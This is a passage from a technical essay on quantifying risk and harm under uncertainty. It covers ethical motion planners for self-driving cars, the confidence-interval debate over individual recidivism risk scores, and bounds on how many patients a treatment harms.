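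The maximin term leaves out probability, so it applies the worst-case rule to outcomes rather than to expected harms. In the example with the truck and the cyclist, harms are around 0.1 to 0.4 while risks are around 0.003, so with equal weights and γ = 1, the maximin term would almost entirely determine the result. Raising the exponent γ to about 7 compensates by shrinking the cyclist's term to 0.001, on a par with the others. But it also magnifies the uncertainty that the planner leaves out, because the 2.5-fold range for the cyclist's injury becomes about 600-fold.

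Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a "selfish" one, which minimises only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignores risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some written to be dangerous, and looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical planner put much less risk on pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish one did, while the risk to the car was similar.

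In the accidents that occurred in the simulation, total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. Both explanations are plausible, but this comparison is the closest thing in the study to a calibration test, and it doesn't confirm that lower estimated risks meant less harm. The other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so the study left out the responsibility principle.

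### Objections to the principles

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) is a critical comment published in the same journal. In Tolksdorf and colleagues' summary, the objection is that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios. Maximin illustrates the concern about context, because the philosopher John Rawls used it to argue about the basic institutions of a society, while the planner uses it to choose a car's position in its lane.

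The principles can conflict. Suppose two road users face risks of 0.001 and 0.004 on one path, and 0.004 each on another. The second path raises the first user's risk without lowering the second user's. With equal weights, the Bayes and equality costs add up to 0.0055 for the first path and 0.004 for the second, so the planner chooses the second path, all else being equal.

The planner rewards an increase in the lowest risk whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on the Bayes principle. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to equality. The 2,000 simulations used equal weights, so the planner rewarded such increases.

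Geisslinger and colleagues presented those weights only as an example and said that society should agree on the real ones. In his dissertation, Geisslinger derived weights from an experiment on people's preferences. This partly answers the objection about conflict, because an experiment can show how much people want each principle to count when two conflict, but it doesn't answer the objection about context.

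Kirchmair and Paulo also think the people have to decide whom the cars should save, according to Hölzer's (2025) review in *Enter Technico* of their later book on moral dilemmas. But the planner would still level down if voters chose equal weights, so someone has to work out how the weights affect the planner's choices before the public votes on them.

### The highest risk over time

A trajectory has a different risk at each moment, and the planner keeps only the highest. Geisslinger and colleagues chose the maximum because the risks of hitting the same person at successive moments aren't independent. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) uses the same method in EthicAR, a system that learns to drive by trial and error.

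The chance of a collision at some point during a manoeuvre is at least the highest chance at any single time step and at most the sum of the chances at every step. If a car drives beside a cyclist for two seconds, with a 1% chance of a collision at each of 20 time steps, the overall chance is between 1% and 20%. If the steps were independent, it would be about 18%. Taking the maximum gives 1% whether or not the steps are independent. If the individual probabilities are right, this method never overstates the overall chance, but it may understate it badly.

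Using the maximum risk across time steps also ignores how long the danger lasts. A path with a 1% chance of collision at each of 20 steps gets a lower risk than one with a 1.5% chance at a single step, although the first may well be more dangerous. Random errors in the individual estimates have the opposite effect and inflate the maximum, because it tends to fall on a step where the planner has overestimated the risk. Monte Carlo simulation of whole paths would avoid the choice between the maximum and the sum, but it takes more computing time.

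Li and Okhrin also save time when they calculate the collision probability. Their program first checks whether the vehicles would overlap if everyone followed the most likely path. If not, it sets the probability to zero, however uncertain the prediction is, so the cyclist 1 metre away would face no risk at all. If they would overlap, it uses:

P = exp(−D²/2)

D is the distance between the two centres, measured in standard deviations of the prediction. The formula therefore scores closeness rather than the probability of a collision. Suppose two cars, each 2 metres wide, are level with each other, and their predicted centres are 1 metre apart sideways with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The probability that they collide is about 98%, but D is 2, so the formula gives 14%.

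EthicAR earns rewards for driving well while a limit restrains its accumulated ethical cost, which uses the Bayes, equality and maximin formulas. Li and Okhrin trained it on 1,300 recorded scenarios from Waymo, the self-driving car company, and tested it on 75 others. With the strictest cost limit, the average risks were:

| Version | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.082 ± 0.054 | 0.398 ± 0.177 |
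| Selfish | 0.041 ± 0.014 | 0.099 ± 0.070 |
| Ethical | 0.029 ± 0.016 | 0.071 ± 0.074 |

The ranges for the selfish and ethical versions overlap almost entirely, but their averages could still differ. If the ± figures are standard deviations across the 75 scenarios, the ethical version lowers the average risk to others by 0.028, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.005 to 0.051. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of scenarios but not in training.

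Li and Okhrin's conclusion that protecting others also protects the car was true at two of their three cost limits. At the loosest limit, the selfish version had the lower risk to itself, at 0.025 against 0.031.

The absolute figures are hard to believe. If 0.398 were the chance of a serious injury in each scenario, the version with no risk cost would seriously injure someone in about 30 of the 75. The numbers may rank the versions correctly, but they aren't reliable enough to compare with a maximum acceptable risk expressed as a probability.

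In one scenario, the car follows a cyclist on a two-way road while traffic fills the opposite lane. The ethical version stays behind the cyclist, while the version with no risk cost tries to overtake through a narrow gap. However, the training cost for pedestrians and cyclists used their recorded paths with some noise added, so the test doesn't show how well the method works with a poor prediction of a cyclist's path.

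### Integrating severity and probability together

Multiplying a collision probability by a single severity assumes that every way of colliding is equally bad. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, instead calculate the severity of each possible collision and weight it by its probability:

R = ∫ s(*z*) p(*z*) d*z*, over all collisions *z*

Here *z* stands for the positions, directions and speeds of the two vehicles. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a collision. If they collide, there is an 80% chance that the car clips the rear of the other car, with a severity of 1, and a 20% chance that it hits the driver's door, with a severity of 20. Multiplying the probability of a collision by the severity of the most likely one gives a risk of 0.01. Integrating over *z* gives 0.01 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20) = 0.048, nearly five times as much.

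To make this fast enough for a moving car, Tolksdorf and colleagues cover each vehicle with overlapping circles and give every pair of circles its own severity. With three circles per vehicle, one estimate takes 0.43 milliseconds on a laptop, barely longer than calculating the collision probability alone. The circles reach slightly beyond the vehicle's outline, so the method cannot underestimate the collision probability for the assumed distribution.

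That guarantee doesn't extend to severity. The method averages severities where circles overlap, and each severity is a kinetic energy multiplied by a weight that Tolksdorf and colleagues chose by hand. The weight is 20 for front-to-side impacts, 5 for frontal impacts and 1 for all others. The result isn't a probability of injury, and the weights have no standard errors.

In three test cases, a car travelling at 50 km/h hits a stationary car from the side. The highest risk in each case was 121,000 for a hit on the driver's door, 107,000 for the front and 69,000 for the rear. This ranking largely reflects the chosen weights, so it shows that the method can distinguish between collisions but doesn't show that it measures injury.

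These cases also show how a bound can unintentionally leave risk out of the estimate. The approaching car's speed has a mean of 13.89 metres per second and a standard deviation of 1.5, but the calculation covers only speeds between 10 and 15. The excluded speeds above 15 have a probability of about 23% and, because energy grows with the square of speed, account for about 30% of the expected energy. The method also treats speed and position as independent, although a car going faster than expected will be further along the road.

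### Collective risk

In the paper on perspectives, Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that earlier planners, including the one from 2023, see risk only from the car's point of view. A driver with a self-driving car in his blind spot knows much less about what it will do than the car does. They define an egoistic cost J_e, which uses the car's uncertainty about other people, and an altruistic cost J_a, which uses the car's estimate of their uncertainty about it. The collective cost is the average:

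J_c = (J_e + J_a) / 2

They also say, mistakenly, that the 2023 planner ignores differences in severity between road users. Its injury formula depends on the masses of both road users and has a separate curve for pedestrians and cyclists. In their own experiments, the severity model gives nearly the same values from the two points of view, so most of the difference comes from uncertainty.

They tested the three costs in 683 simulated scenarios, 547 of them at T-junctions and the rest at merging points or on an American highway. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one lowered the risk cost for every other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own by 7.5% to 8.7%. The purely altruistic planner had the highest total risk cost because it put the car at so much risk.

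The collective planner achieves a good total partly because it is designed to minimise the collective cost. The size of the trade-off is more informative, but it depends on how uncertain other people are about the car. No established model estimates this uncertainty, so Tolksdorf and colleagues set it by hand to low, moderate or high. At one merging point, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when they assumed low uncertainty and waited for a wider gap when they assumed higher uncertainty.

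It is also unclear what harm the altruistic cost measures. A driver who doesn't know the car's plan can swerve dangerously, but the simulated drivers never react to the car, so their ignorance doesn't make a collision more likely. The cost is therefore closer to a measure of the fright a driver feels when a car suddenly cuts in. That fright may well matter morally, but then it needs its own moral weight instead of being averaged equally with the risk of a crash.

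### Choosing what to sense

All of these planners start from a set of inputs. The philosopher Björn Lundgren argued in *Ethical machine decisions and the input-selection problem* (2021) that choosing those inputs is already a moral decision. Designers have to decide what a machine ought to do given its technical limits, how much uncertainty is acceptable in its decisions, and what they may give up to reduce that uncertainty.

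Older people are more easily injured, so a car that recognised them could estimate their harm more accurately. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave out age and gender, in line with ethics committees' requirements. Their curve therefore gives an average pedestrian's chance of injury, which is too low for a frail one. Including age would narrow the range of the harm estimate, but the car would have to classify strangers by age and might prioritise avoiding some of them over others.

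Seemingly technical choices can also affect whose risk the car considers. EthicAR observes only the eight nearest vehicles and the four nearest pedestrians or cyclists, so at a busy crossing it may decide without any information about a fifth pedestrian. Waiting for better information also reduces the distance available for braking. At 13 metres per second, a car travels 2.6 metres if it watches a cyclist for another 0.2 seconds before braking.

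A designer might reply that the expected-harm rule can also handle these choices, by having the car gather information whenever this would reduce expected harm enough to justify the effort. In the example with the truck and the cyclist, knowing the true injury curve would lower the expected risk of 0.0030 by only about 2%, because the car would rarely choose a different path. Better evidence about the position spread would probably be worth more.

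This calculation is useful, but it needs a probability for what the car might find if it looked and a moral weight for any loss of privacy. Designers therefore still face Lundgren's question when they choose those two numbers.

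## Reoffending scores: can one person's risk have a confidence interval?

A reoffending score estimates the probability that someone will commit another offence within a set period. It comes from the same kind of curve that a self-driving car uses to estimate injuries to strangers, but prisons and courts apply it to a named person, who may stay in prison because of the result. The score is only one part of a harm estimate, because a judge still has to decide how serious the offence might be and how to weigh it against a year of the person's freedom.

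### How a score is built

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, describe RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Such a score takes several steps:

1. Developers collect the records of people who have left prison. RisCanvi uses 43 facts about each person, such as age at the start of criminal activity and level of education.
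2. They find out who reoffended. RisCanvi counts people who return to prison within five years to serve a sentence for a new crime.
3. They fit a logistic curve, which gives each fact a weight and turns the total into a probability.
4. They choose cut-offs that divide the probabilities into low, medium and high risk.
5. Staff enter a prisoner's facts, and the program returns a risk level.

Staff weigh this level alongside their own assessment, and judges consider the evaluation when they decide on parole. Other scores are used earlier. *Triage Score* (2026) describes an experiment in Utah in which judges made the first decision about release and bail after an arrest, sometimes with a score called the PSA and sometimes without it. They worked from paper files, without a hearing. In Oregon, a three-question test gives the initial risk level of people entering probation, under a regulation that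 *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) quotes.

The choice of outcome in step 2 can bias the later steps. COMPAS, an American risk score, counts a new arrest as reoffending. Police arrest some groups more often than others, so a score could match arrest rates perfectly and still be wrong about who commits crimes.

### An interval from 2% to 90%

Suppose 100 people had the same score and 30 of them reoffended. A formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927 gives a confidence interval for the reoffending rate of everyone with that score:

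(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of people and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 100, the interval runs from about 22% to 40%.

In 2007, Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke argued that a court needs a second interval, for the individual, and calculated it by setting *n* to 1, which gives about 2% to 90% in this example. They applied both calculations to two tests, the Static-99 for sexual offenders and the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), which sorts people into nine categories. The VRAG data covered 618 people, 192 of whom committed another violent act during up to ten years of follow-up. The table shows the pattern in four of the categories. Its last column comes from *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015), in which Imrey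 and Dawid fitted a single curve to all nine.

| Category | Reoffended | Group interval | Interval with *n* = 1 | Group interval from the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 of 71 (8%) | 4% to 17% | 0% to 82% | 5% to 10% |
| 5 | 41 of 116 (35%) | 27% to 44% | 3% to 91% | 27% to 35% |
| 7 | 41 of 74 (55%) | 44% to 66% | 7% to 96% | 53% to 67% |
| 9 | 9 of 9 (100%) | 70% to 100% | 21% to 100% | 76% to 89% |

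Hart and his co-authors concluded that the group intervals separate only three levels of risk, because the others overlap. The individual intervals overlap almost completely, which in their view made the results "virtually meaningless" for any one person.

The first conclusion is too pessimistic because it treats categories 5 and 7 as one level when their intervals overlap by only a fraction of a percentage point. Comparing the two rates directly gives a difference of 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 34, so they very probably differ. Imrey and Dawid's curve uses the data from every category to estimate each rate, and it separates five levels by the same overlap test. The curve assumes that the logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount from each category to the next. Its interval for category 9 excludes the observed rate of 100%, although a sample of nine people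 is too small to refute the curve.

### Why a sample of one fails

Critics reject outright the calculation behind the second conclusion. Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about ‘margins of error’*, wrote that the individual intervals "pile nonsense on top of meaninglessness".

Their objection is that the 30% came from 100 people, and one person can't reoffend 0.3 times. If researchers had followed a single person, *p* would be either 0 or 1, and Wilson's formula would give 0% to 79% if he did not reoffend and 21% to 100% if he did. Even these intervals are unreliable, because the formula relies on an approximation that needs a larger sample. Imrey and Dawid point out that if the person's true risk were 20%, the "95%" interval would contain it only 80% of the time.

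An interval with a smaller *n* is also still about the group's rate, but describes a study with less data on that group. The *n* = 1 interval would be 2% to 90% whether the 30% came from 100 records or a million, so it doesn't measure how good the test is.

Hart and his co-authors illustrated their method with a card game in which the player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond. The chance of winning is exactly 75%, yet the formula with *n* = 1 gives an interval of 12% to 99%. They took this to show that the player can't be confident of winning a particular deal. That is true, but only because the next card is unknown, not because the probability is uncertain.

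In 2010, Karl Hanson and Philip Howard pointed out that when a yes-or-no outcome is coded as 1 or 0, a 95% prediction interval for one person has to include both values whenever the probability is between 5% and 95%. They imagined a test that reliably sorted offenders into a group with a 94% chance of reoffending and another with a 6% chance. Such a test would transform the work of prisons, but people in both groups would have the same individual prediction interval. Rejecting the test because of these intervals would also mean rejecting a psychiatrist's judgment that one patient is "high risk" and another "low risk", even if the psychiatrist used no formula.

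Hart and Cooke tried again in 2013 with a new model, built from data on 90 sexual offenders, 16 of whom had reoffended or come under new investigation. These intervals were wide too. Imrey and Dawid accept them as valid, but only as intervals for the average risk of people who share a score. The intervals were wide because the sample was small, and more data would narrow them.

### What one person's probability could mean

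Hart and his co-authors were right that people with the same score may differ. Hanson and Howard give the example of a bin of coins from two machines, one making coins that land heads 60% of the time and the other 40%. An inspector who takes 10,000 coins from the bin and tosses each once will estimate the rate of heads at about 50%, give or take one percentage point, although no coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. A group's interval can therefore be narrow even when the risks of its members differ widely.

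Imrey and Dawid show that better statistics can't reveal those differences if each person has only one recorded outcome. Suppose that in one population everyone has a 60% risk, while in another, 60% of people are certain to reoffend and the rest never will. The two populations would produce the same pattern of outcomes, however many people researchers followed. For example, if two people are picked at random from either population, there is a 36% chance that both reoffend, a 48% chance that exactly one does, and a 16% chance that neither does.

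Repeated observations would distinguish the two populations. If researchers could observe everyone over five separate periods, each person in the second population would have the same result every time, whereas about 91% of people in the first would have mixed results. Doctors can observe migraines or epileptic seizures repeatedly in the same patient, but researchers cannot ethically release a violent offender five times to measure how often that person reoffends.

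Imrey and Dawid distinguish individual risk, which belongs to one person and can't be determined from reoffending data, from "individualized" risk, which is the average risk among people who share certain characteristics. Reoffending scores estimate only individualized risk.

The same person has many individualized risks because he belongs to many groups. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, imagines Karl, a student about to take a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be the share of his other exams that he fails, or the share of other students who fail statistics. Both are reasonable, but they will usually differ. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, reports that valid methods in medicine can give the same patient very different risks. Adding more facts about the patient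 doesn't solve the problem, because the group shrinks until only the patient is left.

Dawid also tries the opposite direction, starting with a probability for each person and requiring the probabilities to match observed frequencies, first overall and then within ever more finely chosen subsets. This comes close to fixing one value per person, but the value depends on the available information, and usually nobody can compute it. On this account, "his risk is 30%" is short for "his risk is 30%, given these 43 facts".

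A group interval may be enough for a decision. Suppose a parole board keeps people in prison if their risk is above 50%. An interval of 22% to 40% lies entirely below that threshold, so knowing the group's true rate probably wouldn't change the decision. If the threshold is 35%, the true rate could be on either side. Mossman and Sellke argue that it is still sensible to use the best estimate, 30%, as the expected-harm rule does, and that unknown differences within the group shouldn't change a rational choice. A cautious board would first have to decide whom to protect, since using 40% protects possible victims and using 22% protects the prisoner.

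### Equally accurate models that disagree

Models that are equally accurate overall may still give the same person different scores, and researchers can measure this variation. On COMPAS arrest data, *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) finds that 44% of people receive conflicting predictions from models whose error is within 1% of the best. Replacing the best model with one of the others could change the prediction for as many as 17% of people.

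Probability scores have the same problem, and it may not affect everyone equally. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) measures "ambiguity", the share of people whose estimated risk differs by more than a set amount across competing models. For rearrest predictions, ambiguity was 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanics.

Singh and Castillo found less disagreement in Catalonia. They trained simple scoring models on 10,135 releases from prison and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019. Their search produced 78 models with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups. Two models picked at random gave the same label to 91% of people. But about 30% of people, roughly 560, did not get the same label from all 78 models. Most of these people had scores close to the cut-off.

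The models can agree with each other and still be wrong. If each model mislabels about 35% of people, which is close to the error rate of Singh and Castillo's basic model, and the mistakes are spread as evenly as possible across people, two models will agree about 54% of the time. The observed agreement is 91%, so the models mostly make their mistakes about the same people. All 78 models may therefore give a prisoner a high score and be wrong.

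The range from the lowest to the highest of these scores shows how far one person's result depends on an arbitrary choice of model. It isn't a confidence interval, because it isn't built so that a stated share of such ranges contains a true value. The range also depends on which models the researchers include.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. Compared with their basic model, this policy changed the errors on the test group as follows:

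| | Basic model | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reoffenders labelled as reoffenders | 43% | 28% |
| Reoffenders missed | 17% | 31% |

About 29% of the test group reoffended, so the policy spares roughly 200 people a false label but misses about 77 more reoffenders. Part of the change may come from the search for models with similar error rates, which the basic model did not go through. If these labels decided who stayed in prison, the policy would do less harm as long as missing a reoffender is less than about 2.6 times as bad as wrongly holding someone. Singh and Castillo acknowledge the harm to public safety but note that RisCanvi itself misses 84% of reoffenders.

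The policy may also work partly by correcting a bias. For releases after 2014, the training data included only people who had reoffended, because five years had not yet passed for the others. Reoffenders therefore made up about 55% of the training data, nearly twice their share of the test group. If this imbalance led the models to overestimate risk, lowering everyone's score would help. The policy is also subject to the optimizer's curse, because adding models to the set can lower a person's minimum score but never raise it, even if the new models add no information.

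### Calibration against equal error rates

A score is calibrated within groups if it is calibrated for each group separately, so that a score of 30% means the same for young and old people, or for black and white people. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The developer replied that the same score meant about the same reoffending rate for both groups, and both claims can be true.

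In Singh and Castillo's Catalan records, for example, 36% of people aged 30 or over reoffended, compared with 50% of younger people. Suppose a perfectly calibrated test gives everyone a score of either 20% or 60%, and the prison flags those at 60%. To match the two reoffending rates, the test has to give the higher score to 40 of every 100 older people and 75 of every 100 younger ones.

| Per 100 people | Aged 30 or over | Under 30 |
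|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 75 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 24 | 45 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 16 of 64 (25%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Reoffenders missed | 12 of 36 (33%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |

In both groups, 60% of the people flagged reoffend. But a younger person who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged as an older person who would not.

Better modelling can't remove the conflict. Let *b* be the share of a group that reoffends, *t* the share of its reoffenders that the test flags, *f* the share of its non-reoffenders that the test flags, and *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend. The flagged reoffenders make up *bt* of the group and the flagged non-reoffenders (1 − *b*)*f*, so *v* = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*). Rearranging gives:

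*f* = *t* × *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*

Suppose two groups reoffend at different rates, but a test catches the same share of reoffenders in each group and its flags are correct equally often. The share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags must then differ between the groups, unless its flags are never wrong or it catches nobody. Alexandra Chouldechova published this argument in 2016. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for calibrated probabilities in the same year.

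Singh and Castillo chose to make the error rates similar. Under their lowest-score policy, the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged differed by only half a percentage point between older and younger prisoners. But if the policy's overall error rates applied equally to both groups, and 36% of older prisoners and 50% of younger ones reoffended, a flag would be right about 58% of the time for older prisoners and 71% for younger ones. A judge who read both flags the same way would overestimate the risk of the older prisoners relative to the younger.

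Calibration matters more for choosing the option with the lowest expected harm, because a probability that is wrong for a group makes the harm estimate wrong too. A prisoner who would never reoffend has more reason to care how often the test flags people like him. Choosing between these standards is a moral decision that a larger sample won't settle.

### What judges are told

The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered both group data and group bias in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had received a prison sentence after the judge referred to his COMPAS score, and he argued that this violated his right to an individualised sentence. The court allowed such scores but said that judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. It also required any pre-sentence report containing a COMPAS score to warn the judge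 that:

- the developer has kept the method of calculation secret;
- the scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have asked whether the scores overrate the risk of minority offenders;
- nobody had yet completed a validation of COMPAS on Wisconsin's own population;
- the developer designed COMPAS for prison and probation services, not for sentencing.

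The second warning describes the difference between group and individual risk in words. The court did not require a confidence interval or an error rate, so a judge could read all five warnings without learning how often a high score is wrong.

Some tools report a range. Dawid quotes a typical report from the COVR program, which experts can use when a court decides whether to commit someone to a psychiatric hospital. It puts the likelihood of violence in the next several months "between 20 and 32 percent", with a best estimate of 26%. The wording applies the range to the person, but data of this kind can support a range only for people with similar characteristics. The Static-99R, a later version of the Static-99, also has published intervals. Donaldson, Abbott and Michie (2012) criticise them in *Problems with the Static-99R Prediction Estimates and Confidence Intervals*, which discusses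 their use in hearings on whether to confine sexual offenders after their sentences.

Scores for bail, sentencing and parole are more often given as a number or a category than as an interval. RisCanvi rates risk as low, medium or high. Singh and Castillo cite press reports that prison staff lowered some high scores and gave their reasons, but that prosecutors still used the original scores to oppose release.

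*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) proposes a label showing judges how often a "high violence risk" flag is right. Suppose 3% of defendants would commit a violent offence, and the test is four times as likely to flag them as to flag anyone else. The odds that a flagged person will be violent are then 4 × 3/97, or about 0.12, a probability of 11%. Detaining everyone flagged would mean holding about nine people to prevent one from being violent, and the other eight would not have been violent. A judge might still think detaining all nine was justified if the crime prevented were grave enough.

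The label would be more useful with a range, since the base rate is uncertain. If the base rate is between 2% and 5%, the flag is right between 8% and 17% of the time. From this range, a judge could conclude that the flag is wrong more than four times out of five, whereas an interval of 2% to 90% would be too wide to support a definite conclusion.

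## Medical treatment: bounds on how many patients are harmed

Researchers can't count how many patients a treatment has harmed the way they can count how many released prisoners reoffend, because harm is usually a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. A patient who dies after an operation was harmed by it only if she would have done better without it, and nobody can observe that other outcome.

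In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) use a widely accepted philosophical definition of harm, in which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% recovery rate. Treatment 1 harms nobody, but if half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would otherwise have recovered, treatment 2 harms 10% of patients. Richens and colleagues say that doctors prefer treatment 1, but a machine that compares only recovery rates can't distinguish them.

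### What a perfect trial leaves open

Suppose a trial assigns patients at random to a new drug or to no treatment, and 60% recover with the drug and 50% without it. The trial is so large that chance errors are negligible. If each patient's outcome with and without the drug is fixed in advance, there are four kinds of patient:

| | Would recover untreated | Would not recover untreated |
|---|---|---|
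| Would recover if treated | *a* (recovers either way) | *b* (benefits) |
| Would not recover if treated | *h* (harmed) | *n* (recovers neither way) |

Each patient is either treated or untreated, so the trial reveals only two sums:

- *a* + *b* = 60%
- *a* + *h* = 50%

Subtracting the second from the first gives *b* − *h* = 10%, so the drug benefits more people than it harms, but the trial doesn't show how many it harms. That share could be anywhere from zero to 40%, because only 40% of patients fail to recover when treated. The trial would give the same results if the drug helped 10% of patients and harmed nobody, or if it helped 50% and harmed 40%.

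If *p* is the recovery rate with treatment and *q* the rate without it, the bounds are:

max(0, *q* − *p*) ≤ *h* ≤ min(*q*, 1 − *p*)

The formula gives 0 to 20% for both treatments for the deadly disease. The figures of zero and 10% come from knowing how the treatments work, and the 10% also assumes that treatment 2 is equally likely to kill patients whether or not they would have recovered without it.

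### Sampling error on top of the bounds

In a real trial, the recovery rates are estimates, so each bound needs a confidence limit. The upper bound in the example is 0.4, the share of treated patients who did not recover. With *n* treated patients, the top of its 95% confidence interval is 0.4 + 1.96√(0.4 × 0.6/*n*). The lower bound is zero, so its lower confidence limit is also zero.

| Patients in each group | Estimated bounds on harm | Bounds with confidence limits |
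|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 to 40% | 0 to 49.6% |
| 1,000 | 0 to 40% | 0 to 43.0% |
| 100,000 | 0 to 40% | 0 to 40.3% |

Recruiting more patients removes the margin above 40% but not the gap between zero and 40%. Statisticians call a quantity "partially identified" when even unlimited data would only narrow it to a range.

Sampling error and the width of the bounds can matter at the same time. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) develops approximately optimal rules for choosing treatments in such cases. In its approximation, the sampling error and the width of the bounds shrink together, so that neither drops out of the analysis.

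### An automated decision with the 60/50 drug

A machine that maximises recoveries would give the drug to everyone. Richens and colleagues instead subtract a penalty for harm from the ordinary score. In the example, the net value of treating is:

*b* − (1 + λ)*h* = 0.10 − λ*h*

Here λ is the extra weight on harm. If each harm counts one unit more than each benefit, λ is 1 and the machine should treat only if the drug harms fewer than 10% of patients. That threshold lies between the bounds of 0 and 40%, so even a perfect trial can't settle the decision.

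If λ is below 0.25, the drug is worth giving even if it harms 40% of patients. Above that value, the choice depends on the rule for handling ranges. The worst-case rule withholds the drug. Another rule, minimax regret, looks at how much worse each choice could turn out than the best choice would have been, and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. For a machine that can't choose at random, the results are:

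| Extra weight on harm (λ) | Worst-case rule | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | treat | treat |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | withhold | treat |
| Above 0.5 | withhold | withhold |

At λ = 1, wrongly giving the drug could mean a loss of 0.30 units and wrongly withholding it a loss of 0.10, so both rules favor withholding it. A doctor with good biological reasons to think the drug rarely harms anyone could still reasonably give it.

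Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, used minimax regret to study right heart catheterisation, in which doctors thread a tube into the artery leading to the lungs to guide treatment. Of the 5,735 intensive-care patients in their data, 2,184 had the procedure. An earlier analysis had found that it raised mortality on average, though it can lead to life-saving treatment for some patients. Ben-Michael and colleagues derived rules for which patients should have it, and examined how the rules changed with the weight given to deaths it causes relative to lives it saves. Doctors had not assigned the procedure at random, so the results also depend on the assumption that the recorded patient characteristics account for who received it.

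### Narrowing the bounds

Patient characteristics can narrow the range. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that the tightest possible bounds come from calculating the bounds separately for patients with each set of characteristics and then averaging them. Suppose half the patients in the 60/50 trial carry a genetic marker:

| | With marker | Without marker | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
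| Recover if treated | 95% | 25% | 60% |
| Recover if untreated | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Harmed by treatment | 0 to 5% | 15% to 40% | 7.5% to 22.5% |

The lower bound is above zero, so the drug must harm some people even though it raises the overall recovery rate. The new range still includes 10%, but the machine no longer has to make one decision for everyone. If it treats only patients with the marker, 67.5% of all patients recover and the drug harms at most 2.5%. This is the best choice both with λ = 1 and for a machine that counts only recoveries.

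A marker that doesn't help predict recovery wouldn't narrow the bounds at all. Kallus shows that the bounds meet at a single value only if, for practically every set of characteristics, the outcome is certain under at least one of the two options. Dividing patients into more groups also leaves fewer in each, so sampling error grows as the bounds narrow.

Kallus tested his method on an experiment with unemployed people in France, who received standard benefits, public job counselling or private job counselling. Replacing private counselling with public counselling slightly increased the share who found work within six months. The lower bound on the share harmed by this change was zero when the analysis ignored personal characteristics. Including them raised both the bound and its lower confidence limit above zero, so the change very probably left some people without a job they would otherwise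 have found. The method can identify groups whose average outcome got worse, but not the individuals who were harmed.

In a large randomised experiment, his procedure gives bounds that still contain the true value if the model of how people respond is wrong, although the bounds are then too wide.

Scott Mueller and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a second way to narrow the bounds, which combines a trial with records of what patients choose for themselves. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, work through one of Mueller and Pearl's invented examples. In a trial, 49% of men recover with a drug and 21% without it, so the drug harms between 0 and 21% of men. In ordinary care, 70% of men choose the drug and 30% refuse it, and 70% of each group recover.

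Men who choose the drug and recover make up 49% of all men (0.7 × 0.7). This equals the recovery rate in the treated half of the trial, so men who would refuse the drug never recover if they get it. By the same reasoning, men who would choose the drug never recover without it. The drug therefore benefits exactly 49% of men and harms exactly 21%.

This precision depends on the trial and the records covering the same kind of men, an assumption Dawid and Senn consider very implausible. They cite an arthritis study with two nearly identical parts, in which outcomes for patients on the same drug differed between the parts.

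### Harm and the choice of a dose

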